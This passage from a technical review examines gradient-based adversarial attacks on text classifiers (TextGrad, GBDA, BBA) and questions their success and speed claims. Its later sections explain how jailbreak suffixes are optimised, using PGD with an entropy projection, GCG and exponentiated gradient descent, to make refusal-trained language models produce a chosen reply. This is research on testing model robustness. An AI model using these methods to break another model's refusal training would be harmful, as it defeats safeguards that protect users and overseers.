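Here θⱼ is the score of token j, gⱼ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature. Suppose "good" and "decent" have scores of 1 and 0 and noise values of 0.2 and 0.9. At T = 1 the result is about (0.57, 0.43), while at T = 0.1 it is about (0.95, 0.05). As T approaches 0, the result approaches a one-hot vector, and the probability that a token gets the 1 equals its softmax probability. The classifier receives the token embeddings mixed in these proportions.

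GBDA minimises the average of

margin loss + λ_lm · NLL + λ_sim · (1 − BERTScore)

over such random draws. NLL is the negative log-probability of the whole text under a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. For a real text, it equals the logarithm of the perplexity times the number of tokens. Because every prediction depends on the earlier replacements, this penalty captures many of the interactions that TextGrad's term misses. It requires a language model with the same vocabulary as the classifier, so Guo and colleagues had to train one for BERT.

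BERTScore compares texts using vectors that represent each token in its context. It matches each original token with the most similar token in the new text and averages the similarities, giving rare words more weight. Suppose the words of "the food was good" have weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. If the replacement for "good" has a similarity of 0.8 and the other words match perfectly, the score is 0.92. With λ_sim = 50, the penalty is 50 × (1 − 0.92) = 4, about the size of a typical margin loss. Guo and colleagues set λ_lm to 1 and choose λ_sim between 20 and 200.

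Guo and colleagues illustrate the fluency penalty with a news item about talks on Turkey joining the European Union. With the penalty, GBDA replaces "The European Commission" with "The eurozone Union" and changes the text so that the talks are with Barcelona. Without it, the text contains "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". In an earlier version of the paper, they also attack a report on the number of personal computers. The attack produces "personal consumers" with the penalty and strings such as "Chinalo" without it.

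The penalty clearly removes broken words in these examples, but it does not preserve the facts and may not preserve the correct label. The attack on the computer report changes the prediction from science to business, and an article about a "PC Index" and consumers arguably is a business story. In another example, GBDA changes "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" in a sentence about pesticide limits. The model no longer classifies the sentence as contradicting the accompanying text, and this new prediction is probably correct because the edit removed the negation.

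In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of both penalties in a similar attack on an image generator. The attack alters a prompt but keeps the noun naming the requested object, and it succeeds if an image classifier no longer recognises that object in the generated image.

| Penalties | Success rate (%) | Similarity to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
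| Neither | 91.3 | 0.37 |
| Similarity only | 89.8 | 0.51 |
| Fluency only | 81.7 | 0.79 |
| Both | 81.2 | 0.84 |

The fluency penalty raised similarity more than the similarity penalty did, perhaps because the original prompts were fluent and most altered versions were not. It also accounted for nearly all of the loss in attack success. However, the balance between similarity and success depends on the penalties' weights, and similarity was scored automatically.

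### Do people still give the text its original label?

Hou and colleagues tested this on only 100 film-review sentences, all of which TextGrad and BAE-R had both attacked successfully. Four annotators classified each of the 200 resulting texts, in shuffled order, as positive or negative. They gave the original label in 174 of 400 judgements (43.5%) for TextGrad and 159 of 400 (39.75%) for BAE-R, a difference that could be due to chance. Both shares are below the 50% expected from random answers, so the annotators agreed with the classifier's new label more often than with the original one.

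TextGrad's 93.51% success rate measures how often the attack changes the prediction within its budget. Many of those changes are not evidence of poor robustness, because the attack also changed the review's sentiment.

The valid success rate can't be reliably estimated by multiplying the two figures, which would give about 41%. The 100 sentences were not a random sample of TextGrad's successes, since BAE-R had to succeed on them too. The 43.5% is also a share of judgements, not of texts. An average of 50%, for example, could mean that all four annotators accepted half the texts, or that two of them accepted every text. Guesses on unclear texts raise the figure, while annotators who disagree with the dataset even on unaltered sentences lower it. Hou and colleagues did not include the original sentences as a control. TextGrad also returns the successful text with the lowest perplexity, so it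 may have passed over a less fluent draw that fooled the classifier and kept the label.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a later and much larger study, did include a control. It surveyed 378 people about nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers, though not TextGrad. Participants correctly labelled 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. Their accuracy was among the lowest for attacks that, like TextGrad, take replacements from a masked language model, at 55.4% for both BAE and the related attack CLARE, and 71.1% for BERT-ATTACK. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, not significantly different from the originals.

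The same study found no correlation between the number of changed words and the share of correct labels, but texts with more changes looked more suspicious and preserved less of the meaning. Allowing fewer changes can therefore make an attack harder to notice without making its label more reliable, presumably because one well-placed word is enough to reverse the meaning of a short review.

Automatic grammar checks were also a poor substitute for human readers. Participants reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while the checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

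### Keeping the label is not keeping the meaning

"The service was good" and "the food was good" express the same sentiment but make different claims. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, therefore treats preserving the label as only a narrow part of preserving meaning.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* estimates that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve meaning. Raters saw individual replacements in context, and 24% of the replacements received an average score of at least "somewhat agree" for keeping the meaning. The estimate counts an attack as valid only if all its replacements are, and assumes that each is valid independently with probability 0.24. An attack with two replacements is then valid about 6% of the time, and one with three about 1.4% of the time. The estimate averages these probabilities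 over the numbers of words that TextFooler changed.

Replacements in the same text are not independent. The standard is also strict because one doubtful word makes the whole text invalid. Still, the datasets only partly differ from those of Dyrmishi and colleagues, and most of the gap between 4% and 85.9% probably comes from asking about meaning instead of sentiment.

The candidate lists explain part of the problem. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined BERT's 30 most probable tokens for a word, given the unmasked sentence. TextGrad obtains its candidates the same way. On average, 0.14 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense and 0.58 were synonyms in a different sense. Only 0.09 were antonyms, so an antonym filter removes almost nothing. About 28 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. Some of these may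 be acceptable, because WordNet does not list every suitable replacement, but they mainly have fluency in common.

Some attacks preserve meaning better in long texts. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that human accuracy on altered IMDB film reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals. A long review contains many clues to its sentiment, so a few replacements rarely remove them all. In a factual claim, however, changing one word can change whether it is true. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual check of altered texts from a fact-checking dataset, in which only 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts targeted a classifier trained to resist attack, which may have forced more drastic changes.

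### Checking validity before counting successes

Automatic checks remain common. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text, uses a similarity threshold but acknowledges that people still need to confirm the results. *perturber* (2026) uses a large language model to judge whether two texts mean the same and also measures how much the wording changed, because a judge's approval of nearly identical texts would prove little. However, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) reports that automatic scores agreed poorly with human judgements in an earlier evaluation of adversarial texts.

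Other researchers use human checks to decide what enters their results. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), annotators checked 690 altered claims, and the study dropped every rewriting technique that kept the correct verdict in 80% of cases or fewer. The remaining 15 techniques kept it in 90.22% of cases. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade chains of reasoning, had three annotators check a sample of 500 altered chains. It also removed invalid chains before computing its results, which left 4,687 of 5,000.

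A comparable test of TextGrad would ask people to label a random sample of its successful adversarial texts along with the originals. This would measure the valid success rate directly, by counting an attack as successful only if most annotators gave the altered text its original label.

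## How fast it converges compared with search-based attacks

Hou and colleagues report that TextGrad needs only five PGD iterations to beat the best query-based attack on all five of their datasets. Query-based attacks, such as TextFooler, are the search-based attacks that do not use gradients.

TextGrad's success rate keeps rising after the fifth iteration, so the claim is about when it overtakes other attacks, not when it converges. Each iteration also runs the model on 20 texts, so even a few iterations can be slow.

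### The 2022 experiment

The experiment dates from 2022 and covers classifiers built on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Every attack except GBDA, which has no hard limit, could change at most 25% of the words in each text. TextGrad counts tokens instead of words, so changing a two-token word counts as two changes. When the input was a pair of texts, the attacks could change only one of them.

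The query-based attacks could query the classifier up to 2,000 times per text, far more than most of them can use on a single sentence. For example, if a sentence has 20 words and 10 of them have 50 candidate replacements each, a greedy attack that ranks the words first needs 20 queries for the ranking and at most 500 for the replacements.

*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon et al., 2022) introduced the Blockwise Bayesian Attack (BBA), a query-based method that fits a statistical model to the texts it has already tried and uses that model to choose which texts to try next. Unlike the greedy attacks, BBA can return to a position it has already changed.

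The table shows results against BERT on the SST-2 dataset of film-review sentences. TextGrad ran with its default settings of 20 iterations and up to ten restarts. "Greedy" is the greedy search that uses the same candidates as TextGrad.

| Attack | Uses gradients | ASR (%) | Perplexity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | yes | 93.51 | 266 | 3.65 |
| Greedy | no | 87.79 | 428 | not reported |
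| BAE-R | no | 86.62 | 287 | 1.15 |
| BERT-ATTACK | no | 86.44 | 411 | 1.69 |
| BBA | no | 85.96 | 421 | 9.41 |
| GBDA | yes | 85.70 | 314 | 11.44 |
| TextFooler | no | 82.84 | 431 | 1.03 |
| HotFlip | yes | 56.07 | 278 | not reported |

TextGrad had the highest attack success rate in 14 of the 15 dataset-model combinations. The exception was BERT on AG News, where BBA reached 74.70% and TextGrad 74.51%. BBA's texts were also much more fluent there, with a perplexity of 147 compared with 303 for TextGrad's.

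### Does the five-iteration claim hold?

The AG News results contradict the claim. TextGrad's success rate rises with the number of iterations but stays below BBA's even after 20 iterations with restarts, so five iterations cannot be enough. The claim could still be true if the comparison left out BBA, because the next-best query-based attack on AG News is BAE-R, with 67.97%. The weaker version in Hou and colleagues' main text, that TextGrad needs "less than 8 iterations in all cases", has the same problem.

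The QNLI results suggest that "five iterations" means five per run, with restarts adding more. Without restarts, TextGrad reaches 65.26% after 20 iterations, below the greedy search's 67.95%. If five iterations beat the greedy search on this dataset, the attack must have used restarts. A text that resists the attack would then go through about 50 iterations in total.

The claim is easier to believe on the other three datasets. With 20 iterations and no restarts, TextGrad already beats every query-based attack on SST-2, MNLI-m and RTE, by 1.7 to 3.1 points.

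### Why the greedy search is the most informative comparison

TextGrad and TextFooler use different candidates and search methods, and either could explain the gap in their success rates. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) criticise earlier papers for changing both at once. Their results show how much the candidates matter. They ran the same greedy search against BERT on short film reviews with three sets of candidates and filters. It succeeded on 17.0% of the texts using close synonyms from word embeddings, 53.6% using candidates from HowNet, a database of word meanings, and 54.0% using synonyms from WordNet.

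Comparing TextGrad with the greedy search avoids this problem because both use the same candidates. On SST-2, TextGrad's success rate is 10.7 points above TextFooler's and the greedy search's is 5.0 points above it, so nearly half of TextGrad's lead could come from its candidates. The remaining 5.7 points come from the optimisation, including the sampling and restarts. Across all 15 combinations of dataset and model, TextGrad beats the greedy search by 2.5 to 14.2 points.

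However, this greedy search is one of the weaker methods because it ranks the words only once. A full greedy search tries every replacement at every position before each change, and a beam search does the same for several partly changed texts at once. The next table shows Yoo and colleagues' results when they varied only the search, again against BERT on short film reviews. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

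| Search | ASR, HowNet (%) | Queries, HowNet | ASR, WordNet (%) | Queries, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with words ranked by deletion | 53.6 | 59 | 54.0 | 40 |
| Full greedy | 78.6 | 214 | 59.4 | 69 |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 81.2 | 632 | 65.8 | 303 |

A full greedy search gained 25 points with one set of candidates and 5 with the other. A similar gain with TextGrad's candidates could erase much or all of TextGrad's lead. A full greedy search would also fit within the query limit. In the 20-word example with a budget of five changes, it needs at most (10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6) × 50 = 2,000 queries. Hou and colleagues did not include such a search. Their results show that TextGrad beats a less thorough search over the same candidates, but a thorough one might do as well as TextGrad.

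BBA generates candidates the same way TextFooler does, but its success rate on SST-2 is 3.1 points higher, a hint of what better searching can achieve.

*Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations* (Wang, Wang and Shang, 2025) combines gradient steps with greedy search. It optimises prompts for classification tasks using a relaxation, accepting a change only if it improves on the recent losses. This rule raised accuracy on SST-2 from 75.29% to 88.00%, but lowered it by 2.5 points on a dataset of longer film reviews.

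### The result with a budget of 5%

TextGrad's lead is largest when the attack may change only 5% of the words. Against BERT on SST-2, it succeeds on 31.56% of the texts, compared with 20.11% for the best competing attack, BAE-R. When the attack may change 10% to 30% of the words, the lead is 3.2 to 5.7 points.

Changing 5% of a 20-word sentence means changing one word. A greedy attack that ranks the words first will usually change a highly ranked word, even if a lower-ranked word has a more damaging replacement. TextGrad chooses the position and the token together, which should help most when the attack can't make up for a poor first change with a second.

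Some of the lead could also come from texts in which TextGrad changed two words, since its random draws can exceed the budget. With ten site variables at 0.1 each, 26% of draws change two or more positions. An extra word matters a lot, because TextGrad's success rate rises to 56.78% when the budget doubles to 10%.

With ten replaceable words and 50 candidates for each, there are only 500 ways to change one word, so an exhaustive search could test them all within the query limit. No attack that uses the same candidates and changes only one word could have a higher success rate than this search.

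### Four ways to measure speed

Iteration counts are a poor basis for comparison, because the work in each iteration varies so much between attacks. Comparing attacks by gradient passes, model queries or seconds gives different results.

A gradient pass is one forward and one backward pass through the model for one text. TextGrad uses 20 gradient passes per iteration, so five iterations take 100 and the default 20 iterations take 400, not counting restarts. The 20 final draws add only forward passes.

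Restarts raise the average number of gradient passes. Hou and colleagues report 1.6 to 1.8 restarts per text, which seems to include the first run. On SST-2, the attack fails in every run on 6.5% of the texts and succeeds only after a restart on another 3.2%. If the maximum is ten runs in total, the average is between 1.62 and 1.88 runs, which matches the reported figure. An SST-2 text therefore takes about 640 to 720 gradient passes on average, and a text on which every run fails takes 4,000.

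GBDA uses 100 iterations with ten texts each, or 1,000 gradient passes. A single default run of TextGrad has a fifth as many iterations but needs 40% as many gradient passes.

**Model queries.** A query is only a forward pass, so it takes less compute than a gradient pass, which also includes a backward pass. If the forward and backward passes take about the same amount of arithmetic, TextGrad's 100 gradient passes use as much compute as about 200 queries, and its default run uses as much as about 800. The ranking attack in the 20-word example needs at most 520 queries, and often far fewer because it stops as soon as it succeeds.

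Search-based attacks usually do better with more queries. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares BAE with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of altered texts. BAE reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy from 76.83% to 27.58%, using 59 queries on average. The genetic algorithm reduced it to 5.82% using 92 queries, but it changed 21% of the words, compared with 13% for BAE.

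The number of queries matters most to an attacker who pays for access to a model or can use it only a limited number of times. Such an attacker can only run TextGrad on a different model and hope that the resulting text also fools the target. When Hou and colleagues tested this with their three SST-2 classifiers, 50% to 65% of TextGrad's attacks transferred. Their figures for BAE-R are higher in five of the six pairings, mostly by less than two points, although they describe TextGrad as better than the other attacks in nearly all cases.

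TextGrad needed few iterations but took 3.65 seconds per text on SST-2, about 3.5 times as long as TextFooler and 3.2 times as long as BAE-R. It was about three times as fast as GBDA, which also runs a language model and a similarity model at every iteration.

The 3.65 seconds are for the default settings. If running time were proportional to the number of iterations, five iterations would take about 0.9 seconds, slightly less than TextFooler. The real figure would probably be higher, because generating candidates and scoring perplexity take the same time regardless of the number of iterations. A shorter first run would also fail on more texts, which would then need restarts. Hou and colleagues did not report the time for five iterations, so it is unclear whether that version is faster than the search-based attacks it beats.

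Lee and colleagues designed BBA to need few queries, and it needed fewer than earlier attacks in all their experiments, but it can take longer to run. Fitting its statistical model takes time proportional to the cube of the number of texts it learns from, so twice as many texts take eight times as long. Lee and colleagues reduce this time by dividing the input into blocks and fitting the model to a selection of past texts, but BBA still took nine times as long as TextFooler in the SST-2 comparison. Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries as a proxy for running time, which works only for attacks that spend most of their time running the model under attack.

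### Longer texts could change the order

All these times are for single sentences. Jin and colleagues note that TextFooler's running time grows in proportion to text length, since a longer text has more words to rank and possibly more to replace. In experiments by Yoo and colleagues, greedy search that ranked words by deletion needed 29 to 59 queries for a successful attack on a short film review and 189 to 364 for a longer Yelp review. For full greedy and beam search, the number of queries grows with the square of the text length.

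TextGrad uses 400 gradient passes per run regardless of text length, although each pass takes longer on a longer text. It could therefore catch up with or overtake TextFooler on long documents. But a longer text also has more site variables to optimise, so 20 iterations may no longer be enough. Measuring the running time on documents of different lengths would show which effect is larger.

Researchers are also reducing the number of queries that search needs. The ranking alone takes one query per word, and *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) tries to lower this number by combining a thorough way of selecting words with a more efficient one.

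Someone testing a classifier could run BAE-R first and then use TextGrad only on the texts on which BAE-R fails, about 13% of them on SST-2. The combination would succeed at least as often as TextGrad alone. It would save less time than the 13% suggests, because the remaining texts are probably the ones that need the most restarts. Hou and colleagues mention combining TextGrad with black-box attacks but have not explored it.

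### How soon attacks on programs level off

Srikant and colleagues measured convergence more directly by plotting the success rate of their attacks on computer programs against the number of iterations. With a budget of five sites, joint optimisation of sites and tokens levelled off after about ten iterations. Alternating optimisation, which updates the sites and then the tokens, levelled off after three iterations at a higher success rate.

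An alternating iteration takes twice as much compute as a joint one, so three alternating iterations take as much as six joint iterations. Alternating therefore saves 40% of the compute, although it uses 70% fewer iterations.

Smoothing changes the comparison again, because it averages each gradient over ten points. The table gives the results for Python programs with five sites. Each smoothed update is counted as ten gradients, on the assumption that it uses all ten points.

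| Method | Iterations | Gradient computations | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 10 | 10 | 41.95 |
| Alternating | 3 | 6 | 43.53 |
| Joint with smoothing | 10 | 100 | 48.70 |
| Alternating with smoothing | 3 | 60 | 51.68 |

Smoothing gained alternating optimisation 8 points without extra iterations, but it required ten times as many gradient computations. Ten restarts of the unsmoothed attack would need about as much computation, so comparing the two would show whether smoothing is a better use of it.

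The gain from smoothing also shows that the unsmoothed attacks levelled off at 42% to 44% even though more damaging changes were available within the same budget. Convergence in a few iterations therefore doesn't show that an attack has found a good solution, because the curve also flattens when the attack is stuck at a poor one.

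## Attacks over a language model's whole vocabulary

TextGrad attacks classifiers and allows about 50 candidates at each position. Attacks on generative language models, which write text one token at a time, often allow any token at every position the attacker can change. These attacks succeed when the model produces an output the attacker chose. Researchers use them mainly to test whether a model trained to refuse certain requests keeps refusing, and they call an input that overcomes this training a jailbreak.

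The attacker usually leaves the request unchanged and appends a suffix of, say, 20 tokens. The suffix has no original meaning to preserve and need not be fluent, so the attack doesn't need site variables, a budget, candidate filters or a fluency term. But it has to choose from many more tokens. With a vocabulary of 65,000, there are about 10⁹⁶ possible suffixes of this length, and the relaxed problem has 1.3 million variables, compared with 1,000 substitution entries for a 20-token text in TextGrad.

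### A chosen output as the target

The usual loss is the negative log-probability of a fixed target reply y₁, ..., y_T:

ℓ = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | request, suffix, y₁, ..., yₜ₋₁).

In a harmless test, Geisler and colleagues tell a model not to use the name of a particular fruit. Suppose an attacker wants a three-token reply that contains the forbidden name, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The whole reply has a probability of 0.18, and the loss is 1.71. Because the attacker knows the target in advance, one forward pass over the request, suffix and target gives all three probabilities.

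In jailbreak tests, the target is usually just the opening of a compliant answer. A model that produces this opening often goes on to complete the answer, but a low loss does not guarantee a successful attack because the model sometimes stops complying.

### PGD on relaxed one-hot rows

In 2024, Geisler and colleagues applied PGD to this problem. They represent the suffix as a matrix with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row lies on the probability simplex, and the model receives the corresponding mixture of token embeddings. One iteration has six steps:

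1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the relaxed suffix.
2. Take a step against it, using the Adam optimiser.
3. Project every row onto the simplex, using the sorting method described earlier.
4. Apply a second projection, which makes spread-out rows more concentrated.
5. Take the most probable token in each row and compute the loss of the resulting real suffix.
6. Store this suffix if its loss is the lowest so far.

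The next iteration continues from the mixture rather than the rounded tokens, so small steps can accumulate, as they do in PEZ. At the end, the attack returns the stored suffix.

Like the attack on graphs but unlike TextGrad, this attack computes its gradients at the relaxed point. Steps 4 to 6 address the relaxation gap.

Different token sequences can spell the same text, which also complicates rounding. If the attack chooses the two tokens "de" and "cent", the text reads "decent", which the tokenizer may encode as a single token. The model then receives a different input from the one the attack tested. Geisler and colleagues therefore convert the rounded tokens to text and back before they compute the loss.

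After 100 iterations without improvement, the attack restarts from a one-hot version of a stored suffix. Half the time it takes this suffix from another prompt in the same batch, favouring prompts with a low loss.

### The entropy projection

The second projection limits the Gini index of each row, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

G(s) = 1 − Σⱼ sⱼ².

A one-hot row has G = 0, and a row with n equal entries has G = 1 − 1/n. Geisler and colleagues call this an entropy projection because the Gini index is one of the Tsallis entropies, a family of entropy measures.

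The Gini index has a simple geometric meaning. Suppose a row s has n positive entries, and let c be the row with 1/n at those entries and zeros elsewhere. Since the entries of s sum to 1,

‖s − c‖² = Σⱼ sⱼ² − (2/n) Σⱼ sⱼ + 1/n = Σⱼ sⱼ² − 1/n,

and therefore

G(s) = 1 − 1/n − ‖s − c‖².

Rows far from the centre have a low Gini index. A row meets a target of G* or less exactly when its distance from c is at least

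R = √(1 − G* − 1/n).

If a row is too close to the centre, the projection moves it straight outward to distance R:

s ← c + (R/‖s − c‖)(s − c).

For example, the row s = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is too spread out for a target of 0.5, because the squares of its entries sum to 0.38 and G is therefore 0.62. Its distance from the centre is √(0.38 − 0.333) ≈ 0.216, and R = √(1 − 0.5 − 0.333) ≈ 0.408. The projection multiplies each entry's difference from 1/3 by 0.408/0.216 ≈ 1.89, which gives about (0.65, 0.27, 0.08). The squares of the new entries sum to 0.5, so G meets the target. The distance to the nearest one-hot vector falls from 0.62 to 0.45, so rounding changes the row less.

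Moving outward can make an entry negative. A second simplex projection corrects this, but the result may miss the target Gini index. For example, with a target of 0.4, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) first moves to about (0.63, 0.45, −0.08), and the simplex projection then gives (0.59, 0.41, 0), which has a Gini index of 0.48. Repeating the procedure, now with n = 2, gives (0.72, 0.28, 0) and reaches 0.4. Geisler and colleagues accept the temporary error because the attack repeats the projection at every iteration. More sophisticated procedures did not improve their results.

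The set of allowed rows is the simplex with a ball removed from the middle, so it is not convex. No convex set would work, because any convex set that contains all the one-hot vectors also contains every mixture of them. A perfectly even row therefore has no unique nearest allowed point.

The published pseudocode appears to reverse the condition. It leaves a row unchanged when the row is too spread out (R ≥ ‖s − c‖) and rescales it otherwise. As written, it would return (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) unchanged and flatten (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), which already meets the target, to about (0.66, 0.20, 0.13). That would increase the relaxation error that the projection should reduce.

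*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) repeats the same condition, but its text says that the projection keeps the matrix close to a one-hot matrix, which requires the opposite condition. The paper also restores the brackets missing from the earlier simplex pseudocode, so the authors corrected one misprint and probably overlooked the other. An implementation should leave a row unchanged when ‖s − c‖ ≥ R. It should do the same when the number under the square root is negative, because a row with so few positive entries always meets the target.

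The strength of the projection rises over the first 100 iterations and then follows the learning rate through cycles of 60 steps. It also depends on the difference between the relaxed loss and the loss of the rounded suffix.

### Adding and removing tokens smoothly

Geisler and colleagues also relax the suffix length. Each position i has a variable mᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the token and 1 keeps it. These variables modify attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different positions. Normally, position i gives position j a weight proportional to exp(aᵢⱼ), where aᵢⱼ is a score the model computes. The attack adds log mᵢ + log mⱼ to this score.

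The term log mᵢ is the same for every j, so it cancels when the model normalises the weights. What remains is

weight of position j ∝ mⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ).

If two positions have equal scores but one has m = 1 and the other has m = 0.5, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33 instead of 0.5 each. A token with m = 0 receives no weight. After each gradient step, the attack clips m to the range from 0 to 1, which is the projection onto a box. The attack can therefore delete a token gradually by following the gradient, which TextGrad cannot do because its positions are fixed.

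### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The main competitor is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search-based attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It always works with real tokens. In each iteration, GCG computes the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors and uses HotFlip's linear estimate to shortlist the most promising replacements, typically 256 for each position. It then samples 512 suffixes, each with one token replaced from the shortlist, runs the model on all of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

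For a suffix of 20 tokens, the shortlist contains 5,120 replacements, and GCG tests about a tenth of them. The loss can rise from one iteration to the next, because the current suffix is not among the candidates and all the candidates may be worse.

The gradient only has to produce a good shortlist of replacements, since the attack uses the model's actual loss to choose among them. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the final selection unchanged. But the attack did worse with randomly drawn replacements than with either of the gradients Geisler and colleagues tried in their 2025 experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta.

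Testing candidates takes up most of GCG's running time. On an H100 graphics processor, one iteration took about 1.3 seconds, of which computing the gradient took only 0.1 seconds. A run of 500 iterations with 512 candidates each needs 256,000 forward passes.

GCG replaces exactly one suffix token per iteration, while a PGD step shifts the probabilities at all positions, so the rounded suffix may change in several places at once or not at all.

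### The 2024 comparison

Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GCG and GBDA, which optimises token probabilities using the Gumbel-softmax. The table shows their 2024 results on Vicuna 1.3 7B, an open language model from 2023, after running each attack for 60 seconds per prompt.

| Attack | ASR (%) | Iterations per second | Iterations in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87 | 28.2 | 1,692 |
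| GCG | 83 | 0.3 | 18 |
| GBDA | 40 | 29.3 | 1,758 |

PGD runs 94 times as many iterations as GCG in the same time, but the two methods probably do a similar amount of computation. Memory limited GCG to a batch size of 256 on Vicuna. If this means 256 candidates per iteration, GCG makes about 4,600 forward passes in 18 iterations. Each PGD iteration needs a gradient pass for the mixture and a forward pass for the rounded suffix. If a gradient pass counts as two forward passes, PGD's 1,692 iterations are equivalent to about 5,100 forward passes.

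The 60 seconds are also amortised, because PGD attacks 25 prompts in parallel and Geisler and colleagues divide the running time by 25. The whole batch therefore runs for 25 minutes, at 1.13 iterations per second. Amortised time is a sensible measure for someone who tests a model on many prompts, but an attack on a single prompt would not run at 28 iterations per second. GCG already fills the processor with candidates for one prompt, so it gains less from batching.

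The difference between 87% and 83% is four of the 100 prompts and could be due to chance. Geisler and colleagues had also tuned PGD on 50 of these prompts, using the same model. They base their broader claim, that PGD matches GCG's results up to ten times faster, on curves of the loss and the target's probability over time for several models. The success rate is a rough measure because it counts phrases in the reply instead of judging its content.

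The difference between PGD and GBDA is much larger, although both take many gradient steps that each need little compute. GBDA's random draws are close to one-hot at a low temperature, but GBDA doesn't force the underlying probabilities to concentrate on one token, so two draws from the same probabilities can give quite different suffixes. Geisler and colleagues conclude that the choice of relaxation accounts for most of PGD's advantage over GBDA.

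The ablation only weakly supports the other two components, the variable length and the entropy projection. The average loss was 0.092 (standard error 0.014) without either, 0.085 (0.010) with the variable length alone, and 0.078 (0.009) with both. The total improvement of 0.014 is no larger than the standard error of the first average. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might show a clearer effect.

### The relaxation gap at full vocabulary

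PGD can go many iterations without finding a better real suffix, even after it has narrowed each row to about ten tokens. Geisler and colleagues remark that effective discrete prompts appear much harder to find than relaxed ones.

The size of the relaxed space helps explain this. A row of 65,000 entries can represent mixtures that aren't close to any single token, and the gradient leads toward whichever mixture lowers the loss most. If ten tokens remain with equal probabilities, rounding to one of them discards 90% of the row's probability. Rounding happens at all 20 positions at once, so each token ends up with different neighbours from those the attack optimised it for.

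Experiments on embeddings suggest the same. Zhang and colleagues optimised an embedding to disrupt reasoning models, then examined points along a straight line between optimised solutions. Rounding raised the loss sharply along the whole line, including at the solutions themselves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on defended language models, describes gradient-based attacks on text as brittle because of this rounding step.

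PGD limits the harm from rounding by testing a rounded suffix after every iteration. Only one of, say, 1,700 suffixes has to work, whereas an attack that rounds once at the end tests a single suffix. The extra forward pass is therefore worthwhile even when the relaxed and rounded losses usually differ greatly.

### Exponentiated gradient descent

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, keep the relaxed rows but change how they move. Instead of subtracting the gradient, they multiply each probability by a factor and then divide the row by its sum:

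xⱼ ← xⱼ exp(−ηgⱼ) / Σₗ xₗ exp(−ηgₗ),

where g is the gradient for that row. The factors are always positive, so no entry becomes negative.

Dividing by the sum is a projection too, under a different measure of distance. For a row x of positive numbers, Biswas and colleagues minimise a version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σⱼ yⱼ (log(yⱼ/xⱼ) − 1),

over all rows y that sum to 1. With a multiplier λ for the sum, setting the derivative to zero gives log(yⱼ/xⱼ) + λ = 0, so yⱼ = e^(−λ)xⱼ. Every entry changes by the same factor, and the factor that makes the sum equal 1 is one divided by the old sum. The Euclidean projection subtracts a common number where the KL projection divides by one. The KL projection also needs no sorting.

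Unlike the Euclidean projection, the exponentiated update never reduces an entry to zero, so rows over a whole vocabulary keep tens of thousands of positive entries. In the earlier example, a step that raised the first entry of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) by 0.6 led to (0.9, 0.1, 0) after the Euclidean projection. With the same gradient and step size, the exponentiated update gives about (0.65, 0.21, 0.14).

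Biswas and colleagues found that the relaxation error remained large even with the entropy projection of Geisler and colleagues. They wrote their own implementation because no public code was available. If they followed the printed condition, the projection would have left spread-out rows unchanged, which could explain the result, but they do not describe this part of their code.

Instead, they subtract a coefficient τ times each row's entropy from the loss, and add τ times the negative logarithm of the row's largest probability. The first paper presents both terms as ways to concentrate the probabilities. But the attack minimises the loss, so subtracting entropy spreads the probabilities out. The extended version, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025), correctly describes the entropy term as smoothing.

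With equal coefficients, the two terms partly cancel. For a row with two tokens, their sum is lowest at probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.22, which is between an even row and a one-hot row. The largest probabilities still rose considerably when Biswas and colleagues added both terms. This can happen because the rows start out nearly even, and from there the combined terms push them toward more concentration.

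### What the convergence theorem covers

Biswas and colleagues prove that their basic update converges to a critical point if the learning rate is small enough and the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. They note that models with non-smooth components, such as the ReLU function, do not meet the Lipschitz condition, and that the theorem does not cover the version with the Adam optimiser, which they use in their experiments.

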